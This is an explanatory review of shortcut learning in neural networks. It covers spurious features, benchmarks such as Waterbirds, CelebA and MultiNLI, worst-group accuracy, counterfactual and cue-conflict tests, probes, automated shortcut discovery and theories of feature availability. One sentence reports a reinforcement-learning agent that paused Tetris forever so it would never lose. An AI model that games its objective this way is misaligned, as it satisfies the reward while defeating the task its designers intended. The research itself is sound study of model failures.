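# Shortcut learning and spurious features in neural networks trained across varied environments

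## What a shortcut is, and when a feature counts as spurious

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network learns a rule that works on its training data but fails elsewhere, because the rule relies on something that merely tended to accompany the right answer. The standard example is a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so the network can do well in training by classifying the backgrounds and ignoring the animals. The best-known version appears in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), where an imagined network labels green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel" and then misclassifies cows on sandy beaches. The idea goes back to a real observation in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image tagger gave "cow" 99% confidence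 for a cow on a pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two photographs of cows by the sea.

A made-up example shows why training favors the background. Suppose half the training photographs show cows and half show camels, and the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of them. The network can identify the animal correctly by its shape in only 92%, because the animal is blurred or half hidden in the rest. A rule based on background then makes 5 errors per 100 training photographs and a rule based on shape makes 8, so training to minimize errors favors the background rule. If both rules are then tested on photographs in which each animal stands on grass half the time and on sand half the time, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, while the shape rule's stays at 92%.

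Using both cues would not stop the network from relying on the background. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, background and shape disagree in 12.2% of the training photographs. The background is the correct cue in most of these disagreements, which make up 7.6% of all training photographs, compared with 4.6% where shape is correct. The most accurate way to combine the cues is therefore to follow the background whenever they disagree, which gives the same answers as using the background alone.

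In this example, the animal's shape is the *core feature*, a property of the input that determines the right answer in every setting the designer cares about. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the answer in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation may not hold in other data. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and succeeds on data like the training data. The move to balanced backgrounds is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the network later receives.

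Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It looks for the network f that minimizes the average error over all n training examples pooled together,

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its correct label. Nothing in the formula refers to shapes or backgrounds, or to where an example came from. A photograph's source can matter, though. An *environment* is a source of data, or a setting for an agent, with its own distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of cow pictures show green pasture and another where 90% do, a difference that disappears from view once someone shuffles the two sets together.

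Real environments can differ much more. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from fixed, motion-triggered wildlife cameras. It mislabeled 19% of new images from the camera locations it had trained on and 41% of images from other locations in the same region. Background is an obvious possible cause, but perhaps not the only one. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the other locations was still more than twice the rate at the training locations.

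It also helps to split data into *groups*, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. A thousand of the imaginary training photographs would contain 475 cows on grass, 475 camels on sand, 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. The background rule gets every photograph in the last two groups wrong, so its worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where the model does worst) is zero, while its average accuracy is 95%. Waterbirds is a real dataset much like this. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes it as birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which match the type of bird in 95% of training images and half of test images. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training examples, according to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019).

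The same reversal also occurs in a task that doesn't involve photographs. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained models to predict how often one search algorithm would beat another, given numerical summaries of the problem to be searched. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the solutions' scores without reordering them changes some of the summaries but not the correct prediction. A model given all the summaries explained 85% of the variance on ordinary test problems and 23% on stretched ones. A model given only the summaries that stretching cannot change explained 45% on both.

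Tanaka and colleagues also formally define a spurious feature as one that carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks in training, but carries no such extra information in deployment. For the cow classifier, the extra information comes from blurred photographs in which the network can detect the grass but not the animal.

### Why a held-out test set does not reveal a shortcut

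Researchers usually shuffle the examples they have collected, train a network on most of them and test it on the rest. Both parts are therefore samples from one distribution. Backgrounds match animals in 95% of the held-out photographs too, so the background rule scores about 95% there, while the shape rule scores about 92%. A larger test set would only make these estimates more precise, and a researcher who keeps whichever network scores best will keep the one with the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can lower the test error of a model trained with ERM when the test data come from the training distribution.

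A model can rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature predicts equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two situations. In the first, the best predictor on data like the training data must use the spurious feature, as in the 95-to-92 example. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may reflect information that the image does not contain, and they would be missing in real use. In the second, the core feature would do just as well, and nothing in the training data favors either feature. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many predictors with about equal held-out scores.

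"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" looked for underspecification in networks for vision, medical imaging, language and health records by retraining them with only arbitrary choices changed, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. Networks with matching held-out scores performed differently on tests of their behavior outside the training distribution. This gives a rough way to tell whether a network relies on a spurious feature because it truly predicts better or because of underspecification. If the feature predicts better, every retrained network should show much the same defect, whereas under underspecification the defects vary from run to run.

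A held-out set can still help detect the shortcut, but only if someone already suspects the background. They can then sort the held-out photographs into groups and detect the shortcut from the 5% that are exceptions. This method doesn't work for some datasets because they have no exceptions.

### Shortcuts, memorization and plain incompetence

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a dataset of pictures of stars and moons and trained a small network to tell them apart. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task perfectly on both the training and held-out images: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters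 moved the objects.

Their classification of decision rules sorts every possible rule by how far it keeps working. Most rules fail even on the training data. Of those that fit the training data, some fail on new data from the same source, and these are overfitting. Of the rules that pass that test as well, shortcuts fail when the distribution shifts and the intended solution does not. In terms of cows and camels, with the same illustrative numbers:

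| Rule | Training photographs | Held-out, same source | Balanced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at random (incompetence) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Memorize each training photograph, guess on others (overfitting) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Go by background (shortcut) | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Go by shape (intended solution) | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The pattern of errors across groups, not the last column alone, distinguishes a shortcut from a general failure to learn. A network that cannot tell animals apart errs in every group, whereas the background rule classifies every cow in a pasture correctly and every cow on sand incorrectly. A network using this rule consistently applies something it learned, though not what was intended. Geirhos and colleagues also mention the reverse error, where a network may label a green hillside with no animals on it a "herd of grazing sheep".

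Memorization is harder to separate from shortcuts in practice, because one network can do both. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated a cow-and-camel task in which the background matched the label for 90% of training examples and was quicker to learn than the animal. When the examples had no individual noise to memorize, the model learned the background first, but reducing its errors on the other 10%, the exceptions, then led it to learn the animal, and it did well on every group. When each example carried its own random noise, the model kept using the background for the majority and used the noise to memorize the exceptions. Training error reached zero, which removed any pressure to learn the animal, and the model failed on new exceptions. Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this result for linear models. So a perfect training score is no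 evidence against a shortcut, and the 5% of odd photographs in the cow example might not help a large network at all.

### Spurious for whom?

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task the designer has in mind. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with the Waterbirds dataset. If the task were to classify birds by the habitat they are standing in, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those that careless data collection introduces, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. Either kind can lead to a shortcut, so a correlation that exists in the world can still be spurious for a given task.

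Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on which shifts the designer expects. If a cow classifier will only be used on photographs from the same pastures and deserts, it does better with the 95% rule than with the 92% one, and it is hard to say what would be wrong with using it. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that people use context too, and describes a spurious feature as harmful when it alone triggers the label for an object that isn't in the image.

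For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers to find out how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. In 44% of the papers, the researchers objected that the correlation would not generalize to new data, and in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task. In 28% they raised harm to people, and in 18% they objected that the correlation was unlike human reasoning (a paper could count more than once). Only 4% used a causal definition, although statisticians define a spurious correlation as one that is not causal.

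These standards can conflict. In online comments, mentions of minority groups are correlated with abuse, and Bell and Wang call that correlation true and stable. A toxicity filter that used it might generalize well but penalize harmless posts that mention those groups. Bell and Wang also object that papers which appeal to generalization rarely specify the data they mean, and no rule generalizes to every possible distribution.

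It isn't clear that a purely formal definition avoids this problem. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note that the field has no agreed definition and propose one that compares how strongly two features mislead a model. They prove that, under this definition, a core feature is never a shortcut, and that at least one shortcut feature exists whenever a model gets some but not all answers right. The definition seems too broad for most purposes, because it would attribute a shortcut to a network that only has trouble with blurred photographs.

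One might still hope that enough data would settle the matter without anyone's intentions. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that pooled data cannot. Their example has a label and two features, say the shape of a handwritten digit and its color. In the pooled data shape matches the label 75% of the time and color 85%. Two different worlds produce exactly these data:

- Shape is stable. It matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while color matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
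- Color is stable. It matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

Once the environments are mixed, each combination of shape, color and label is as common in one world as in the other, so no algorithm trained only on the mixture can determine which world it came from. Lin and colleagues used Colored MNIST, a dataset of red and green handwritten digits from Arjovsky and colleagues, for the first world and built a variant of it for the second. They trained networks on both with ERM, and training accuracy was 86% each time. On new images in which the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy was 80% where color was the stable feature and 14.5% where shape was. The networks relied mostly on color in both worlds, which was sound where color was stable but a shortcut where shape was. A record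 of which environment each example came from would distinguish the two worlds, since only the stable feature keeps the same relation to the label in both environments.

### Beyond labeled photographs

The cow classifier learns from labeled examples, but shortcuts also arise under other kinds of training. In *reinforcement learning*, a network controls an agent, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn to play Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it would never lose.

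*Pretraining* is a first round of training on a large, general dataset, and *fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. Beery and colleagues pretrained their wildlife classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and then fine-tuned it on the camera images.

*Meta-learning* trains a network on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one from a few examples. In *in-context learning*, a network works out a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights, as when a language model receives a few labeled sentences and then labels another. The same ambiguity can arise with in-context learning. If every cow in the examples stands on grass, the examples are consistent with "cow" meaning either the animal or the field.

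## How reliance on a shortcut is tested

Most tests for shortcuts use examples in which the core feature and the suspected spurious feature lead to different answers, such as an image of a cow on sand. Researchers can collect such examples, make them by editing ordinary ones, or build artificial ones. They can also look for the spurious feature in the network's internal activity, although finding it there does not mean the network uses it.

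### Balanced groups and worst-group accuracy

The most common test measures worst-group accuracy. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define the corresponding error as the largest average loss in any group g:

max over g of E[loss(f(x), y) | g].

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group, just as worst-group loss is its highest loss on any group. Much of the research uses three datasets that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* divided into groups in 2019.

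The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut from an existing collection of photographs and pasted onto pictures of ocean, lake, bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labeled as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. Pasting the birds onto chosen backgrounds made it possible to balance the backgrounds in the test images but not in the training images.

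CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is the person's sex as the dataset records it. Researchers did not create the correlation between the two, so they cannot produce more of the rare cases on demand.

Each MultiNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Crowdworkers tended to use negation when they wrote contradictions, so the spurious feature is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The official test set is available only through online leaderboards that don't give scores by group, so the 2019 paper reshuffled the public data and set aside half for validation and testing.

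*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the training groups for the two image datasets, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists those for MultiNLI:

| Dataset and label | Training examples | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird | 3,498 on land | 184 on water |
| Waterbirds: waterbird | 56 on land | 1,057 on water |
| CelebA: not blond | 71,629 women | 66,874 men |
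| CelebA: blond | 22,880 women | 1,387 men |
| MultiNLI: contradiction | 57,498 without negation | 11,158 with negation |
| MultiNLI: neutral | 66,630 without negation | 1,992 with negation |
| MultiNLI: entailment | 67,376 without negation | 1,521 with negation |

The three correlations differ in how much they help predict the training labels. In Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right answer for 95% of training images. In CelebA, 98% of the men and 76% of the women are not blond, so a rule based on sex alone can do no better than always answering "not blond". In MultiNLI, 76% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of all hypotheses contain such a word.

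A small calculation shows how an average can hide a failing group. The accuracies below are invented, and the other figures come from Waterbirds.

| Group | Share of training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 72.95% | 2,255 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 3.84% | 2,255 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.17% | 642 | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.04% | 642 | 96% |

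Weighting each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training images gives an average of 97.2%, which estimates accuracy on an ordinary held-out set. The unweighted average over the balanced test images is 87.0%, and worst-group accuracy is 60%. If the network got every waterbird on land wrong, the weighted average would still be 96.5%.

Real networks behave similarly. The 2019 paper trained standard networks with ERM and reported average accuracies weighted in the same way. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%; on CelebA, they were 94.8% and 41.1%; and on MultiNLI, 82.5% and 65.7%. All three networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly, so the failures appeared only on new examples. Stopping the Waterbirds training after one pass through the data lowered average accuracy by only 3.5 points, to 93.8%,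 but lowered worst-group accuracy to 6.7%.

Worst-group accuracy can be noisy because the worst group is often small. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so one photograph changes the accuracy for that group by more than half a percentage point, and the standard error at 41% accuracy is about 3.7 points.

A low score also doesn't establish that the spurious feature caused it, since a group can simply be hard. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two explanations. They trained one model with ERM and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, which penalizes use of the spurious feature. They then compared how probable each model made the correct labels in the worst group:

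K = log [ P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | ERM model) ].

A high K suggests that the correlation made the group difficult. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++, another image benchmark. Reweighting is an imperfect remedy, so a low K could partly reflect its weakness. However, Bell and colleagues got almost the same values with a method that trains directly on the worst group. They also found that the best method on Waterbirds ranked second to last on NICO++. Since K was low for MultiNLI, the 65.7% there may have less to do with negation words than is usually implied.

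### Counterfactual pairs

A *counterfactual pair* consists of two inputs that differ only in the suspected shortcut. For Waterbirds, one could paste the same gull onto a lake and onto a forest and subtract one output from the other. If the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 on the lake and 0.6 in the forest, changing the background shifts the probability by 30 percentage points for that gull. Averaging this difference over many birds gives the overall effect, which would be zero for a network that used only the bird's shape.

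The advantage of pairs over groups is that both images contain the same bird, so neither is harder to classify for some unrelated reason. Blond men and blond women in CelebA may also differ in hair length, lighting or pose, so a gap in accuracy between them could come from any of these. Pairs are hard to make for CelebA because editing a person's apparent sex changes much of the face.

Text poses a similar difficulty, since deleting a word such as "never" usually changes a sentence's meaning. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) instead had a language model rewrite MultiNLI examples. In one example, the premise says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis denies this because "no one knows this construction style". The model reworded the hypothesis to say that the temples cannot use the form because the style is unknown, and it dropped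 the word "all" from the premise in two places. The two sentences still contradict each other. If a classifier becomes less confident that they do, it was relying partly on the original wording.

Reliance on a shortcut can be tested by comparing a model's outputs on a pair of inputs that differ by one edit, such as a sentence with and without a negation. The pair measures the effect of the whole edit, which can also change the sentence's length or naturalness, so a change in output might not be due to the negation. A pair can also miss a shortcut when two shortcuts support the same answer, because removing one leaves the other in place. A large effect shows that the model relies on the feature, but not that the feature is spurious, since changing a gull into a sparrow should also change a bird classifier's output.

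### Inputs in which two cues conflict

A *cue-conflict* input contains two features that point to different answers, and the network's answer shows which one it followed. In the best-known test of this kind, from 2018, Geirhos and colleagues examined whether image classifiers recognize objects by shape or by texture. They used a program that repaints one photograph with the surface patterns of another, producing images such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant.

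The test has 1,280 such images in 16 categories, made from 160 photographs for shape and 48 for texture, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Its score is

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape counts the answers that match the shape and n_texture those that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. Convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers at the time, mostly followed texture, while people mostly followed shape.

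This result seems less secure now than it did in 2018. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that answers by shape 8% of the time and by texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%, although the first barely recognizes either cue. Many of the images are also hard to interpret. When 88 people classified samples from the test, their agreement was 0.73 on shape but only 0.29 on texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

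Test results also depend on which answers are permitted. When the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested could give any answer they had learned, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. When answers were limited to a few preselected categories, as in the usual scoring, the figures were 20% and 30%. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share matching the shape rose from 16% to 40% with the same networks and images.

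*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found another confound by removing the conflicting texture from the background of each image and leaving it only on the object. The shape information stayed the same, but the networks' shape bias rose by as much as it does when networks are trained on repainted images, a common way to make them rely on shape.

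Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 clearer images. It presents shape and texture separately and scores a network by how high it ranks the correct answer among all its possible answers (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/100 for hundredth). ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. The lower figure doesn't quite show that the older one was wrong, because the new test no longer puts shape and texture in conflict. It measures how well a network recognizes each cue alone, and a network that recognizes both equally well might still follow texture when they disagree.

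Results for more recent models depend on their training and the test used. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that convolutional networks still lean toward texture, while generative models, which learn what images look like as well as how to label them, lean toward shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks mainly followed texture on a new set of conflicting images, and networks trained with guidance from language moved toward shape. Kim and colleagues tested three versions each of OpenCLIP, which learns from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. All three versions of DINOv2 but only one of OpenCLIP showed a significant preference for shape on the old test, while all six models did on the new one.

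Relying on texture may not be a shortcut if the network will only be used on ordinary photographs, which don't show keyboards made of elephant skin. Cue-conflict tests are more informative when the conflict could plausibly occur in use. They also work outside image classification, for example in games where experimenters move a coin or a piece of cheese from its usual place, and in the tool calls of fine-tuned language models.

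### Reading a feature from internal activity

The tests so far compare a network's outputs, but researchers can also use a *probe* to examine what the network computes before its output. An image classifier usually has an *encoder*, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and a *classification head*, which turns the embedding into an answer. To probe for background, a researcher freezes the encoder, collects embeddings of images with known backgrounds and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the background from them. A linear probe can only add up the numbers with fixed weights, so if it predicts the background accurately, that information is easy to extract from the embedding.

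A "background" probe needs training images in which birds and backgrounds vary independently. If they match in 95% of the images, the probe can score about 95% by detecting the bird, so a high score is weak evidence that the network represents the background.

A probe can recover the background perfectly from a network's embedding even if the network doesn't use the background to classify the image. Suppose the embedding consists of two numbers, z₁ for the bird's shape and z₂ for the background, and the head computes 1·z₁ + 0·z₂. The probe can read the background from z₂, but changing the background never changes the answer. A linear probe can also miss information that the network does use, if the network stores it nonlinearly.

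Probes are still useful for measuring how tempting a shortcut is. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained linear probes on 512 Waterbirds examples with two different encoders:

| Encoder | Background | Label |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | about 65% | about 95% |
| ResNet-50 | about 81% | about 85% |

With two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%. A head on top of DINOv2 therefore receives a clear signal about the bird and a faint one about the background, while a head on top of ResNet-50 receives signals of similar strength about the two.

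If the background matches the bird in 95% of training images and the probe's errors are independent of the match, predicting the label from the decoded background would succeed roughly 78% of the time with ResNet-50 (0.81 × 0.95 + 0.19 × 0.05) and 64% with DINOv2. Predicting it directly from the bird is better by 7 points with ResNet-50 and 31 with DINOv2. Waterbirds is therefore an easier test with DINOv2 embeddings than its reputation suggests. Harutyunyan and colleagues made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a strong background signal to the embeddings.

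To test whether a network uses a feature that a probe can read, researchers have to change the feature and watch the output. They can change it in the input, using counterfactual pairs, or erase it from the network's internal activity, though erasure tends to remove other information too. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions that carried shortcuts in BERT, a language model from 2018, its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples fell by about 15 points, so those directions must also have carried information that the task needed. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) helps explain why. It scored individual neurons in image classifiers by their dependence on spurious features and found that the networks only partly separate these features from others, to a degree that varies between architectures.

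### Proposing shortcuts automatically

The tests above begin with a suspect, such as the background or the word "never". UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, looks for suspects in text data and then checks whether a classifier relies on them. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
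2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, and repeat the check on separate data.
3. A screening test looks at examples that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one it suggests, and checks whether the classifier predicts the suggested label there unusually often.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, which doesn't see the intended label, judges what the label now is.

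A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the suggested label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant. On MultiNLI, removing duplicates and faulty code left 172 of the 625 proposed patterns, and the ten highest-ranked were tested on the classifiers. UNMASK confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, with the same patterns confirmed in all three training runs. Five of the ten are listed below. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

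| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | BERT's average drop | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| Opposite absolute terms, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 points | BERT only |
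| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not become a shortcut in the model. This is hard to accept for BERT, because the drop is nearly as large as the one for negation words and the test had only 27 pairs. They calculated that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. RoBERTa is a better example, because its average drop was under 3 points on the same edited sentences for the three patterns confirmed only for BERT.

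Some of the edits are wrong. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 98 removed the pattern and 94 kept the label. For MultiNLI, 45 of 50 kept the label. Even a perfect classifier would lose confidence in the original label when an edit changed the correct answer, so if 10% of edits did this, they could lower average confidence by up to 10 points without any shortcut. The true contribution is probably much smaller, because the reviewer considered all five MultiNLI label changes borderline and many of the same edits barely affected RoBERTa. The second language model agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of a separate set of examples, chosen because people disagree about them.

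UNMASK also removes patterns together when several occur in one example, so each measured drop is an upper limit on what a single pattern contributes.

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not, the procedure confirmed all ten of its patterns for both models. Six of the patterns contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities. The largest drop, about 66 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Calling reliance on insults a shortcut is debatable, because an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. But the edited comments were supposed to remain toxic, so the result suggests that the models are poor at recognizing toxicity expressed in other words.

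On two sets of film reviews, UNMASK found strong correlations between sentiment words and ratings but confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since words like "terrible" express the sentiment the task is about. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, though, so the result mainly shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words.

### The need to guess the shortcut first

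Groups, counterfactual pairs, cue-conflict images and probes all require someone to name the feature in advance. A network that relies on a photographer's signature could still score equally well in all four Waterbirds groups, because nobody sorted the images by signature. The image benchmark SpuriVerse narrows the search by starting from mistakes that models have already made, but this approach finds only shortcuts that have caused visible errors.

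UNMASK has a language model guess at possible shortcuts, but it allows only patterns that can be written in one line of code, which excludes topic and writing style. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran its first two steps on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. None of the 95 patterns proposed for the section on following precise instructions passed the statistical tests. The researchers could not tell whether that section has no surface patterns or only ones that the code cannot express.

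## Why training settles on one feature over another

In the cow-and-camel example, training favored the background because it was right more often than the half-hidden animal. But networks sometimes rely on a feature that is right less often than another one in the same data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains such cases by a feature's predictivity and availability. *Predictivity* is how often the feature gives the right label in the training data, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

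### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could change one quantity without the other. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Both numbers follow bell curves with variance 1, centered on y·μ_s and y·μ_c, and they may be correlated. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, and a larger μ makes the guess better: a μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%. The network never receives the two numbers themselves. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

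x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Raising the amplification α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without changing what it reveals about the label.

An ideal classifier would therefore ignore amplification. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, the core feature's is 90% and their correlation is 0.6, the best classifier gives z_c about 2.5 times the weight of z_s, however loud the shortcut is. To compare a trained network with this optimum, the researchers test both on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two hidden numbers and compute

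reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| ),

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier,

where ŷ is the predicted class, coded as 0 or 1, and n is the number of combinations. A classifier that uses only the shortcut has a reliance of 1, and one that uses only the core feature has −1.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on this shortcut even when it was less predictive than the other feature. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Networks with purely linear units showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, was enough to produce it.

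Hermann and colleagues support the contrast with a proof about very wide two-layer networks. In a linear network, amplification does not affect the output's sensitivity to each feature. In a ReLU network, the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α·μ. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85% and the core feature's is 90%, the output becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times the core feature's. This formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. It depends on several approximations, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

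Linear models can rely on spurious features too. In these artificial data the two classes overlap, so no linear rule gets every training example right. With enough input features, though, many linear rules fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent moves toward the one that achieves a fixed margin on every example with the smallest weights. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* shows that this favors high-variance features, because a rule can use them with smaller weights. Each direction adds v²/λ to the sum of squared weights, where λ is the direction's variance and v is how much the rule uses it after all directions are rescaled to the same variance. A feature on five times the scale has 25 times the variance, so it adds 1/25 as much for the same v. In a simulation like those of Bayat and colleagues, where random noise lets a model memorize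 the exceptions, rescaling the data before fitting ("whitening") brought worst-group accuracy close to 100% when there were fewer noise features than examples.

In photographs, availability may depend partly on how much of the image a feature covers. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on images of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label. The network relied on the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. They also used images from Waterbirds, keeping the bird 99% predictive of the label. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell far more than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's color all helped.

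Availability is harder to define than predictivity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists competing definitions of a "simple" feature, including one whose decision boundary needs few straight pieces, one that varies slowly across the input, and one that a linear probe can read before training starts. Availability is also hard to measure independently of predictivity. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label, and the measure could miss a second shortcut that the network learned later.

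How available a feature is also depends on the network. In Paren's tasks, the network must determine whether the number of ones in a hidden half of a bit string is odd, which is harder to learn for longer strings. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, handled noisy labels better than multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers) but often failed to learn the rule for long strings, even when it was highly predictive. The perceptrons showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily with more data. Architecture may not explain the whole difference, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptrons at the same width setting and used different regularization.

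### How an easy feature uses up the error

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. The gradient of the loss explains much of it. For a common loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), m is the *margin*, which is positive when the network's answer is right and grows with its confidence. Each example pulls on the weights with a strength of

1 / (1 + e^m).

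The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5 when the network assigns both classes equal probability, about 0.02 at a margin of 4, and nearly 1 when the network assigns the wrong class a probability close to 1.

Suppose that the animal's shape gives the right label in every training photograph and the background does in 95%, but the background is easier to extract and the network learns it first. The background's weight grows until the 95% of photographs that push it up are balanced by the 5% that push it down, at a margin of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. All the photographs still pull the network toward shape, but their average pull has fallen from 0.5 to 0.095, about a fifth of what it was. If only one photograph in a thousand were an exception, the pull would fall to 0.002. With no exceptions, it would keep shrinking toward zero. When there are exceptions,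 half of the remaining pull comes from them, and it disappears if the network memorizes them.

The network learns the background faster at first because that feature is amplified more. In a linear model, doubling a feature's amplification makes its contribution to the output initially grow four times as fast, because amplification multiplies both the gradient on the feature's weight and the effect of that weight on the output.

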